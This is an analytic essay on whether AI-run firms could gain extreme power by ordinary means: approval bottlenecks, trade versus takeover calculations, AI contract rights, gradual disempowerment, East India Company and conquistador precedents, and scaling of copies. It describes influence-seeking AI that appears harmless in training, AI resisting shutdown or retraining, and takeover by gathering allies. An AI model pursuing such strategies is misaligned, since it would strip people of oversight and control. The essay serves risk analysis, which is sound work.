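Luuk concludes that chokepoints slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. This is true relative to how long each agent would otherwise take, as Amdahl's law predicts, because delays make up most of the schedule of an agent that wastes little time. In absolute terms the regular agent loses more, about 56 units in the digital setting against 41 for the superintelligent agent. In this model, permission reduces the superintelligent agent's large lead but doesn't remove it, since that agent finishes sooner with chokepoints than the regular agent does without them.

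These results come from a simulation whose parameters Luuk chose. Nobody has measured how often a regular researcher picks the best idea, or found that an approval takes as long as 20 tests. The upper bound also follows from the definition of intelligence. Since β can't exceed 1, no agent can be more than ten times faster than one with a β of 0.1. Luuk presents the model as an illustration of an argument, not as an empirical model of deployed AI. The model leaves out competition between agents, and it holds the time per test fixed, so an agent can't invent quicker tests.

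One of Luuk's easier settings is closer to an ordinary plan. In it, the agent starts with 70% of the answers and faces no useless ideas, and the superintelligent agent is only 1.8 times faster than the regular one. People already know how to found firms and buy buildings, so extra intelligence may add less to those tasks than to the search for a new weapon. The agent would still lack what Luuk calls control, the set of actions it has the permission and means to carry out.

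### Many plans during one wait

Amdahl's law, as applied here, limits how far the duration of a plan can fall, but not throughput, the number of plans completed in a year. A person who spends 40 days thinking about each plan, and starts the next one while waiting for replies to the last, can start about nine a year. An agent that thinks ten times faster can start one every four days, or about 91 a year, with 16 under way at any time. Throughput is ten times higher, but each plan still takes 64 days, about a third less than the person needs. A thousand copies of the agent could start 91,000 plans a year.

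High throughput is enough when the attempts are small and independent, as with local bookkeeping firms. It helps much less when each step depends on the result of the one before. If a bank lends only to companies with three years of accounts, a thousand new companies will all wait three years. Reinvestment is also limited because a firm can't spend a profit before it arrives. With plans of 64 days, an agent completes five rounds of earning and reinvesting in a year, compared with three for the person. Luuk similarly argues that running many experiments at once produces more results, but often can't bring forward the one that matters, and needs money and permissions of its own.

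Waits can also get longer when many people apply at once. A licensing office that handles 200 applications a month would need almost 38 years to get through 91,000. The office could use AI to work faster, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect that kind of institutional change to be slow.

### Work without waits, and permission for sale

Some work involves very little waiting. Luuk accepts that in purely digital settings an agent can test ideas at computer speed, and gives financial transfers and changes to cloud servers as examples of actions that could finish before anyone could intervene. Writing software also needs few outside approvals. In May 2026 Google reported that a few dozen agents had written an operating system for about $917, with no human guidance during the final run. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the announcement, partly because Google had released neither the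 code nor the logs and because the single prompt was many thousands of lines long. They still counted it as evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Finding customers for an operating system takes longer, because each one has to decide to trust it.

Permission can also be bought or delegated. A firm that lacks a licence can hire someone who holds one or buy a company that has it. An owner tired of approving payments can authorise an agent to spend up to a monthly limit, so one signature covers thousands of transactions. Some chokepoints are harder to pass this way, such as banks' checks on who is behind an account.

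Supporters of the waiting view recognise this weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a business loses most of the benefit of automation if a human has to approve every AI decision. Either the human starts approving decisions without really reviewing them, or the business loses out to a less careful competitor, so Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits and monitoring. Luuk also expects commercial pressure to wear away approval steps that cause delay, and proposes dividing authority so that an important action needs approval from several people through separate channels, and persuading or paying one of them isn't enough. This works only where somebody has an interest in keeping the approvals separate. A bank may have that interest, but a business owner who profits from the agent's speed may not.

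### A critique, and the evidence since

*AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. A transformation could take decades and still be unlike any earlier one. This objection matters for the ordinary-plan claim because that claim sets no deadline. A firm that took thirty years to reach a position where nobody could overrule it would still have extreme power. A slow rise gives other people more time to notice and respond, but that matters only if they use the time.

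The critique also challenges the argument that no AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. It objects that if every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the human team, the claim is true by definition. Chess players once made a similar case for teams of humans and computers, which for some years beat computers playing alone. According to the critique, the human partners stopped adding anything in about 2013. Similarly, the people in an AI-run firm could still hold the licences and sign the contracts but have little to contribute to its decisions.

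Part of the disagreement is about which past technologies AI resembles. The critique questions whether electricity is a good comparison for something that does people's thinking for them, and Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) calls AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. That argument can't be settled quickly, but there is already early evidence on some of the more specific claims.

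Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting, especially people working in teams with simple tools. The evidence has moved against this prediction but has not yet disproved it. The critique cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which finds that language models have overtaken the median member of the public and trail superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, by about 20%. The institute's latest projection is that models will match superforecasters by the middle of 2027. Matching them would not refute the prediction, since AI would have to do meaningfully better.

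The critique cites a 2025 controlled experiment in which GPT-4, when it could tailor its arguments to its opponent, was more persuasive than humans in most debates. Losing a debate does the listener little harm, so the result hardly tests a prediction about self-interest. The critique also mentions suicides that people have linked to chatbots. Those cases involve terrible harm, but they can't show whether an AI is more persuasive than a trained human would be.

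The claims about software look weaker than they did in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasised how much engineering it takes to turn a model into a reliable product, but the critique reports that some companies now write very little code by hand, and that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote about 90% of its own code. This also casts doubt on the guide's judgement that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, although writing code is only part of AI research. The guide says the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself, but that better technical design would still not remove obstacles outside the system.

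The claim that AI would change the economy slowly has held up best. The journalist Derek Thompson disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's dangers but accepts their account of jobs. As they summarise Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable. Narayanan gives the example of radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, but projections still show the profession growing for decades. But national statistics are a poor guide to any one company. An AI-run firm that added $10 billion to American output in its first year would raise the total by about 0.03%.

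## The case that AI would gain power by trade and delegation

Banks, clients and licensing offices can slow an AI-run firm down, but they can also gain by dealing with it. Some researchers expect AI to get most of its power through such dealings. People would trade with AI systems and leave more decisions to them because the results were good, and nobody would have to seize anything. These researchers disagree about whether that would be a good outcome.

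### Why trade might cost less than conflict

Matthew Barnett, a former researcher at Epoch AI, gives the optimistic version. A powerful agent whose goals people don't share can try to take over the world, or it can work within the law, get very rich and buy what it wants. Barnett thinks the lawful course usually serves the agent better, because a failed takeover could lead to its destruction or legal penalties. Even planning a takeover is dangerous, since each new ally might expose it. In the discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a 2024 forum post, a participant appeals to the view, common among social scientists, that parties usually do better by trading than by going to war if they are rational, well informed and able to negotiate.

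Whether an agent would gain more by trade or by takeover depends on the takeover's chance of success. Suppose lawful business would bring the agent 10% of the world's resources, while a takeover would destroy a quarter of them and give the agent the rest if it succeeded, or nothing if it failed. With a 10% chance of success, the attempt is worth 7.5% of the world's resources on average, so trade is better. The attempt becomes better when the chance of success exceeds about 13%. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, classic arguments for AI catastrophe avoid this calculation by assuming that AIs could take over very easily and by many routes.

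In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett described a world in which people receive less than 1% of income but live well and are treated well. He thought this outcome was acceptable and more or less the default. Whether the AIs in such a world would have extreme power depends on who controls the courts and armies. If the AIs did, people's comfort would depend on the AIs' continued goodwill or self-interest.

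### Rights that change the payoffs

Under current law, an AI system is property. Its owner can delete it, retrain it and keep everything it earns, so an AI with its own goals has nothing to trade with. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. Legislators are considering bills on AI-run companies.

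Salib, who teaches law, and Goldstein, a philosopher, support the proposal with a game-theory model of humans and AIs. They assume the AIs are strong enough to resist human control but not strong enough to win a conflict without losses. An attack by humans includes shutting an AI down or retraining it, and an attack by AIs is anything they do that would stop people from pursuing their own goals.

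| AIs | Humans | Payoffs under present law | Payoffs with contract rights and repeated trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Attack | Stay peaceful | AIs 5,000, humans 0 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| Stay peaceful | Attack | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 0, humans 5,000 |
| Stay peaceful | Stay peaceful | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each |

Under present law, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A side that attacks gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful.

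A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. A right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably help either. AIs would need to get more than 1,000 to obey rather than attack, and humans would need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer using the AIs over leaving them alone. A total of 5,000 can be divided to meet both conditions, but no division would meet both if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999.

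Courts can, however, enforce small contracts, such as an exchange of computing time for a vaccine design. Each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3 and lets them trade again, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

This sum gives a trade in the distant future the same weight as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more rounds are needed, but with enough discounting no number of rounds is sufficient. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. An agent could therefore discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer peace if it traded daily, but by no more than 0.06% if it traded once a year. The payoffs are illustrative, so these thresholds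 aren't forecasts, but for an agent that discounts the future to prefer peace, trade has to be frequent or valuable compared with what an attack could win.

Peace also depends on trust. Even with contract rights, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking first, because it then gets 1,000 instead of 0. If peace is worth 5,100 to each side, attacking is the better choice once a side thinks the chance of being attacked is above 9%. If peace is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83%. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be large enough to sustain cooperation, and think that granting the rights would itself signal peaceful intentions.

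Salib and Goldstein's evidence from human conflicts is encouraging but indirect. In one randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side could copy itself, as AIs can. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a right to reproduce freely, because a population of coordinated copies could upset the incentives for peace. An ordinary plan gets its scale from copying, so their proposal would let an AI-run firm have a bank account but limit how many copies it could create to do its work.

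### When trade stops paying

Trade can continue even if AIs are better than people at every task. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, saving its chips for more valuable work.

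This reasoning fails if people use up something the AI is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy, so an AI short of energy would have a reason to do the maintenance itself and take the electricity. *AGI and war* raises the broader objection that advanced AI could remove a reason conquerors now have to spare people. Most of the value of production now comes from human work, so killing people destroys the most valuable thing a conqueror could win.

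A stronger AI could also keep trading while leaving people with very little. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war between AIs and people that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect to get 40% of the resources from war, so both prefer a deal that gives them more than that. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 95%, they could expect 76% from war and people could expect 4%. A peaceful deal would still be better for both, but people might have to accept 5%.

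The deal also depends on each side judging the other's strength correctly and believing its promises. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* that both are especially difficult between people and AI, partly because AI systems are hard to interpret and their capabilities are hard to measure. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for an agent that gains a lot from trade and whose abilities people understand. It is weaker for an agent that can hide a growing advantage, because that agent has less reason to make a deal.

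### Part of the world

An agent might get some of what it values without taking over anything. In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, imagines an agent that wants red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could spread the pattern by designing a popular logo, making videos or coining slang for it. Grace guesses that such methods are more promising than secrecy for an agent that is more capable than a person but unable to take over the world. She suggests that taking over 1% of the world might bring something like 1% of the future in expectation, so seeking total control isn't obviously a better use of effort.

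That comparison assumes the agent values resources in proportion to their amount, so it is indifferent between a secure 1% of the world and a 1% chance of all of it. An agent with modest wants would choose the secure share, but one that places great value on having everything might gamble.

An agent that promotes its values openly gives people more opportunity to object than one that hides them until it can win. But Grace notes that an AI that talks to billions of people every day could subtly take its values for granted in conversation, which would be much harder to spot than a logo. She is unsure whether the result would be bad. Stripes would hardly burden people, but a value that demanded all of their time would be a heavy burden.

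### Losing influence without a plot

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described how delegation could go wrong in *What failure looks like* (2019). In its first part, people use machine learning to pursue goals they can measure, and those goals gradually diverge from what they want. A police force can lower reported crime by suppressing complaints. Investors can own shares in ever more profitable companies while being manipulated by their advisers into believing they have some effect on the world. People do get richer for a while, and the loss of control looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying, so there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

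The second part is about systems that seek influence. Developers keep the systems that perform well in training, so a system that seeks influence has a good reason to perform well. It stays useful and appears harmless until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. Christiano expected this to end in obvious destruction, which goes beyond trade and delegation. But he also described quieter endings, in which commanders find that automated forces ignore their orders, or influence-seeking systems gain control while operating legally.

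*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could gain power without seeking it. In its account, institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Pay for labour equals about 60% of US output and consumer spending about 70%, so companies generally need people both to do the work and to buy the results. If AI did the work more cheaply, competition would push companies to replace their workers and then, as Narayanan and Kapoor also warn, to stop reviewing the AI's decisions.

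The labour share has stayed close to 60% for over a century, through many waves of automation, which is a reason to doubt that it will collapse. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to more complex ones, whereas AI could compete with people across nearly all mental work. Their claim is a prediction about future systems, so the labour share's past stability does not confirm or refute it.

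### Economy, culture and state

People might hope to use one institution to correct another, for example by electing a government that taxes AI companies and supports displaced workers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can make matters worse:

- Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. Looser rules and a friendlier public then increase their profits.
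- A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages depends less on its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments do. If it also automates its police and army, it no longer needs as many people to carry out its orders.
- AI systems that write the news, entertain people and keep them company can change what people want, including what they demand from companies and governments.

Attempts to solve the problem can shift it elsewhere. If a government pays everyone an income from AI profits, people depend on the government instead of employers, and the government has less need of them. If it regulates AI-made media to protect public debate, it gains power over what people hear. Each measure might still be worthwhile, but it makes it more important that the government remains answerable to its citizens.

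Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay prosperous while their share of economic influence shrinks. This closely resembles the outcome that Barnett finds acceptable, but Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen ends. Here the optimists and pessimists disagree more about how much the outcome matters than about what will happen. In the absolute form, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. This could happen through lawful purchases alone. It differs from wealth concentrating among a few people because even the owners might lose control.

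### Taking decisions back

Delegation is easy to reverse at first. A client who dislikes an AI bookkeeper can hire a human one. That becomes harder if young people have stopped training as bookkeepers. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in such skills even before AI has fully replaced them. They argue that the loss of human influence could eventually become effectively irreversible.

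Christiano made a stronger claim in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could stop them from changing course. Well before that point, trying to reverse alone would harm a country, because in his 2019 account states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Reversal would then require many countries to act together.

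However, accounts of gradual disempowerment commonly assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes in a critique of two of them. A recession, a war or a scandal could interrupt that progress while people still do most of the work. Narayanan attributed only a small share of American working hours to generative AI, which suggests that this period could be long, because most employers could still have gone back to their old methods. Reversal would become difficult much earlier in activities such as software, where AI already does a large share of the work.

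### Where the three views differ on facts

Karnofsky's case from numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor's case from waiting and permission, and the case from trade and delegation give different answers to these questions:

- How much more can a million copies accomplish than a thousand, once someone has to divide and check their work?
- How much of an ordinary plan consists of waiting that neither money nor better work can shorten?
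- Would AI systems from competing companies cooperate with one another more readily than with people?
- Will people let AI systems spend money, sign contracts and control property without approving each decision?
- Will human work remain valuable to AI-run firms after AI can do most of it better?
- Will people notice their loss of influence while they can still reverse it, and will enough of them act together?

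## What history shows about ordinary routes to great power

No AI-run firm has become very powerful yet, so the closest evidence on these questions is the history of companies and small groups that gained great power by methods their contemporaries would have recognised. Few companies gained more power than the English East India Company, which began as a group of London merchants and came to govern most of India.

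### The East India Company

In 1600 Elizabeth I granted the 218 merchants of the East India Company a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade with the East. The Company could sell tradeable shares, so it raised much more money than the family partnerships typical of the time. According to Open's essay *The First Predator*, its charter did not mention holding territory overseas but did include a right to wage war.

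The Company was tiny next to the states it traded with. Around 1614 it had 30 ships, a dockyard and a permanent staff of six, who worked in the governor's house. The Mughal emperor at the time ruled about 100 million people. For more than a century the Company ran trading posts in India with the consent of local rulers. It fought European rivals at sea. On land, its forces were at first a handful of guards, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*.

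In 1739 the Persian ruler Nadir Shah defeated the Mughals and carried off treasure worth about £87.5 million. The empire broke up into competing states, and the English and French East India Companies began to build armies of Indian soldiers. In 1757, at Plassey, the English Company's commander, Robert Clive, faced the ruler of Bengal with about 3,000 men against 50,000. Clive won mostly through bribery and treachery. Mir Jafar, the ruler's commander, had agreed to change sides. Mir Jafar took the throne afterwards, and the Company gained £2.5 million.

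At Buxar in 1764, about 7,000 East India Company troops beat nearly 40,000 opponents. The following year the defeated emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, and within a few years 250 clerks backed by 20,000 Indian soldiers effectively ruled Bengal. Cartwright explains in *The Armies of the East India Company* that trade and land taxes then paid for a larger army. By the early nineteenth century the army had at least 250,000 men, about twice as many as the British army. By the mid-1850s the Company governed two thirds of the subcontinent. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and the Crown took over its territories the next year.

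The East India Company grew rich through trade, but it needed an army to become a government. It traded for about 150 years while governing very little land, then gained control of most of India in less than fifty. Even the tax grant of 1765, which looks like a commercial contract, came after a military defeat. Clive dictated the terms, and the emperor accepted them in Clive's tent. The Company's military campaigns also relied on much ordinary dealing. Bankers and bribes helped it win at Plassey, and friendly princes later sent troops to fight beside its own. But the princes and bankers had more reason to deal with the Company because it had an army.

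Open suggests that the most important cause of the Company's success may have been the support of Parliament, which supplied ships and soldiers against the French. Nearly a quarter of the MPs who voted to let the Company keep its tax rights owned its stock. At one time, customs duties on its imports provided a tenth of the government's revenue.

That support gave Parliament power over the Company. By 1772 plunder and famine in Bengal had cut the Company's tax income so badly that it was £1.5 million in debt and owed another £1 million in unpaid tax. Parliament rescued it the next year and in return began to regulate it. Later governments took away its trading monopolies and finally its territory. Although the people of Bengal couldn't overrule the Company, Parliament could, so even at its height the Company didn't have extreme power in the sense used here.

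An AI-run firm could repeat most of the commercial steps. To repeat the armed ones, it would need a government willing to let it raise an army, or a country whose government had collapsed.

### Three conquests by small forces

The Company needed a century and a half before it could conquer territory, but some Spanish and Portuguese commanders moved much faster. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) uses three of them to argue that a small force with modest advantages can sometimes conquer a large part of the world.

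| Commander | Force at the start | Target | Outcome | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men in 1519 | Aztec Empire, several million people | Took the capital in 1521 | 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors in the final assault |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 men in 1532 | Inca Empire, which was much bigger | Seized the emperor at once, but full control took until 1572 | Inca generals and puppet emperors |
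| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 men, from 1506 | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean | Achieved most of his aims by 1513 | Local allies, and more support from home than the others had |

Kokotajlo was responding to the idea that an AI starting in a laboratory would need godlike abilities to take over, because it would have to be stronger than everyone else combined. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described conquest as largely diplomatic. A commander wins one fight, gains allies, uses them in the next fight, and persuades more people that he is the safest person to obey. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, only about one in a hundred soldiers in Cortés's army was Spanish.

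Kokotajlo thinks better technology only partly explains the European conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He suggests that the Europeans also had more experience of such conquests. The Portuguese had spent a century taking ports along the African coast, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. An AI would have no such experience, but Kokotajlo thinks greater intelligence might make up for that. The claim about ordinary plans can't assume greater intelligence, so the AI copies would have to learn from practice, for example in thousands of small negotiations.

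Kokotajlo also concludes from the three cases that AIs might take over even while competing fiercely with one another. Cortés was acting illegally, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his own to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. Pizarro's side fought a civil war in the middle of its conquest. But the Spaniards' quarrels helped the Aztecs and Incas only briefly, because neither empire managed to ally with one Spanish faction against another. Modern governments and companies would find it easier to use some AIs against others, since they can rent or build AI systems of their own.

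### Disease, divisions and steel

Barnett, who expects AIs to prefer trade to conflict, was among those who objected that Kokotajlo had underrated the role of disease. Kokotajlo first added a caveat that such conquests might happen only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three history books. Afonso succeeded without any epidemic, and Kokotajlo points out in comments on his essay that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the city, and that it killed Cortés's allies as well.

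This reply is stronger for the start of Cortés's campaign than for the end, because the epidemic came before his final victory. It is weaker still for Peru, where a plague and a civil war had begun before Pizarro arrived. Afonso's success doesn't settle the matter either, since he was only trying to hold ports.

A stronger objection is that many local peoples were already hostile to one another and looking for allies, as a participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk argues, citing the history *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. The Tlaxcalans, who sheltered Cortés after he fled, wanted to defeat the Aztecs and found him useful. For years after the conquest, the Spanish mostly worked through local elites and the existing system of tribute. On this account, Cortés took the top position in an existing political structure, with an army made up mostly of his allies' soldiers.

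That makes the conquest less impressive as a feat of 500 men, but the precedent is just as worrying. Modern societies are divided too, and an AI-run firm could offer each party, region or industry something it wanted. The Tlaxcalans thought they were using Cortés, but the Spanish later broke their treaties with them. The biggest difference is that the Tlaxcalans had never seen a European conquest, whereas people today have had years of public warnings about AI.

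The American conquests are also debatable examples of ordinary plans. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were ordinary in Spain but new to the Aztecs and Incas, for whom they were close to exotic technology. Kokotajlo answers that the advantage was limited, because many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour and the expedition was nearly destroyed several times. Afonso is the better example of success without exotic technology, because his opponents sometimes had more cannons than he did, although he also had a king's backing.

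### The comparison with corporations

The history of corporations suggests that size and persistence are not enough for extreme power. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) applies the standard argument for AI catastrophe to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, such as higher revenue, that differ from what people in general want, and they can do things far beyond any individual. By the same reasoning, they should be about to take control of the future. They do cause serious problems, but Grace thinks people have generally kept those problems under control, so the argument must be leaving something out.

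Her comparison fits the ordinary-plan claim especially well because a large corporation already has two of the three multipliers, scale and persistence. It can employ hundreds of thousands of people, and it outlives its staff. The East India Company, for example, lasted more than 270 years. A corporation lacks the third multiplier, speed, and it also lacks copies that all pursue the same goal.

The usual reply is that corporations are made of people, who leave, leak secrets and disagree with their managers. The Company's history supports this. Clive brought home a personal fortune of £234,000 from a province whose ruin later nearly bankrupted the Company, and the Company's own soldiers began the rebellion that ended its rule. Grace anticipates this reply and accepts that such differences could matter, but she says that anyone who relies on them has to build them into the argument for AI catastrophe.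 The argument would then depend on AI systems being more unified or more capable than corporations.

In an AI-run firm, exact copies of the AI may work towards the same end without resigning or selling secrets to a competitor, but the people they hire to sign leases and visit clients can still do both. Even a corporation whose staff all agreed would face competitors, courts and legislatures, and a government could break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

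Grace adds that individuals get most of their power from the society around them. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch water, while an average American today can order goods from across the world. Building the atomic bomb took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. She therefore expects an AI somewhat more capable than a person to gain influence mainly by selling its work. This is an ordinary route to power, but the AI gains little from it as long as its owner keeps the proceeds.

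### How many tried, and how many succeeded

Famous conquerors and companies are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that succeeded. Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to suit his argument. All three commanders came from the same small region within a few decades, and the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. Before he found Afonso, he had also predicted that there would be a third example. This supports his view that such successes were not a coincidence, but looking for a third success couldn't show him how many expeditions had failed.

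When someone asked Kokotajlo after his talk about failed expeditions, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He added that the same thing had nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro. Two successes and six to twelve failures would be a success rate of 14% to 25%. That is high for such an ambitious project, but the number of failures is a guess from memory, and nobody in the discussion offered a systematic count.

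The success rate for companies depends even more on which ones you count. Five European countries had trading companies competing in India, and one company ended up ruling most of it. That one-in-five rate is less encouraging than it sounds, because only one of them could have won and all five were unusually well connected. The successes would be a tiny fraction of all the firms that have ever traded abroad.

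For power over the whole world, the number of successes is zero, and nobody knows the number of serious attempts. Suppose there have been 1,000. A standard statistical rule for a run of failures, which divides 3 by the number of attempts, gives an upper limit on the success rate:

**3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%, with 95% confidence**

A single person would therefore be very unlikely to succeed. But if the true rate were as high as 0.3%, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The true rate might be far lower, or zero. The calculation also treats the attempts as independent, but copies of one model share blind spots, and once people discovered one attempt, they would be on guard against the rest.

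What stopped the earlier attempts matters as well. Four human limits, most of them on Mowshowitz's list, appear repeatedly in these histories.

| Limit | A case | How far it would apply to copies of an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Alexander the Great died at 32, and his empire soon broke up | Very little, if backups survive |
| Succession | The Mongol Empire split in a war between heirs | Somewhat, because a developer may replace the model with one that has different goals |
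| Divided loyalty | Fellow Spaniards killed Pizarro in 1541 | Less among exact copies, but fully among human staff and allies |
| Attention | While Cortés was away fighting the force sent to arrest him, the Aztec capital turned against the men he had left there | Very little, because copies can work in many places at once |

Succession may have limited the size of empires more generally. Another participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk estimated that large premodern empires rarely held more than about 60 million people, and that the Mongols, who reached about 110 million, split within a generation. That limit looks doubtful, since the Mughals ruled about 100 million people in the early seventeenth century and kept a vast empire until 1739. But the Mughal and Inca cases both show how much an outsider can gain when rivals are fighting to rule a large state.

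An AI that escaped all four limits would have a real advantage over Cortés or Alexander, but less of one over a company. The East India Company had escaped death and, for the most part, succession, because it could replace its directors without a war. It had also reduced the problem of attention by employing people across two continents. Those advantages helped it conquer much of India, but they didn't stop Parliament from changing the terms on which it operated.

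## What more copies add to output

Large corporations already have scale, so an AI-run firm's advantage over them depends partly on how much each extra copy adds. Ten copies of an AI bookkeeper can serve about ten times as many clients as one, but assigning ten copies to the same business plan won't make it ten times better, and they may spend much of their time reading each other's drafts.

Economists describe this with a parallel exponent, λ. Charles Jones used it in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), where the output of L researchers rises in proportion to L^λ instead of L. For copies of an AI, this gives:

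**total output = one copy's output × L^λ**

If λ is 1, twice as many workers produce twice as much, and if it is below 1, they produce less than that. Jones expected a value below 1 because the more people work on a problem at once, the more often two of them find the same thing.

| λ | Output of 1,000 copies (one copy = 1) | Output of a million copies | Extra copies needed to double output |
|---|---|---|---|
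| 0.5 | 32 | 1,000 | 4 times as many |
| 0.75 | 178 | 31,600 | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Twice as many |

So a million copies accomplish between 32 and 1,000 times as much as a thousand copies, depending on λ. The exponent also determines how many copies are worth paying for, because a firm gains from another copy only if the extra output is worth more than the computing it uses. If one copy working alone produces output worth 100 times its running cost, profit peaks at 2,500 copies when λ is 0.5 and at about 32 million when λ is 0.75. A single project could therefore profitably use almost none of Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of workers in the first case, and about a tenth of them in the second.

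The exponent applies to copies working on one project, and a firm can have many projects. If λ is 0.5, a million copies on one project produce 1,000 times as much as one copy. The same copies split evenly across 1,000 unrelated projects produce about 31,600 times as much as one copy. This favours plans made up of many small, separate businesses, as long as the businesses don't compete for the same clients.

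### The exponent for research

Nobody has measured λ for large numbers of AI copies, and it is hard to measure even for human researchers. In Jones's model, the number of new ideas each year depends on L^λ and also on A^φ, where A is the stock of existing ideas. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and if it is negative, they make them harder. When growth is steady, the model gives:

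**growth rate of ideas = λ × growth rate of researchers ÷ (1 − φ)**

Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and the stock of ideas by 1%. A λ of 1 with a φ of −3 fits those figures as well as a λ of 0.5 with a φ of −1. Long-run growth statistics therefore can't separate the effect of crowding (λ) from the effect of ideas becoming harder to find (φ). Modellers often assume a λ somewhere between 0.5 and 1, and the output of a million copies differs a thousandfold between the two ends of that range. The historical data also come from gradual growth in the number of researchers, so they are weak evidence about a sudden millionfold increase.

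People also disagree about whether extra researchers would help AI research without more computing power for experiments. Some expect a large population of copies to design better experiments and get more from the same chips, while others expect the copies to be held up waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to data from four AI companies and got opposite answers. In one model, labour could largely replace computing. In the other, which allowed for the growing size of leading AI models, labour and computing were each of little use without the other.

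An ordinary plan needs less research but has a similar bottleneck, because a firm with a thousand pricing schemes still needs clients to try them on.

### Channels between workers

Duplication is one reason λ can fall below 1. Another is coordination, the work of dividing tasks, communicating, checking and merging results. If every worker may need to talk to every other, a group of n workers has n(n − 1)/2 possible channels. Ten workers have 45 channels, a thousand have 499,500, and a million have about 500 billion.

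The software engineer Fred Brooks used this reasoning in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding people to a late software project tends to make it later, which is now known as Brooks's law. New recruits need training from people who were doing the work, and everybody has more colleagues to consult. Training is less of a problem for AI, because a new copy can start with the same skills and written briefing as the others, but adding copies still increases the need for consultation if their tasks affect one another.

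Hierarchy reduces the number of channels because each worker reports to one supervisor. A million copies in groups of ten need 100,000 supervisors, who need 10,000 supervisors of their own, and so on through six levels to a single copy at the top. This adds about 111,000 copies, or 11%, and cuts the number of channels from 500 billion to 1.1 million. However, a message between two copies in distant branches may have to pass through eleven supervisors, each of whom may shorten it or leave something out. Hierarchy works well when supervisors can summarise what their groups are doing, but badly when a small detail in one group's work changes what another group should do.

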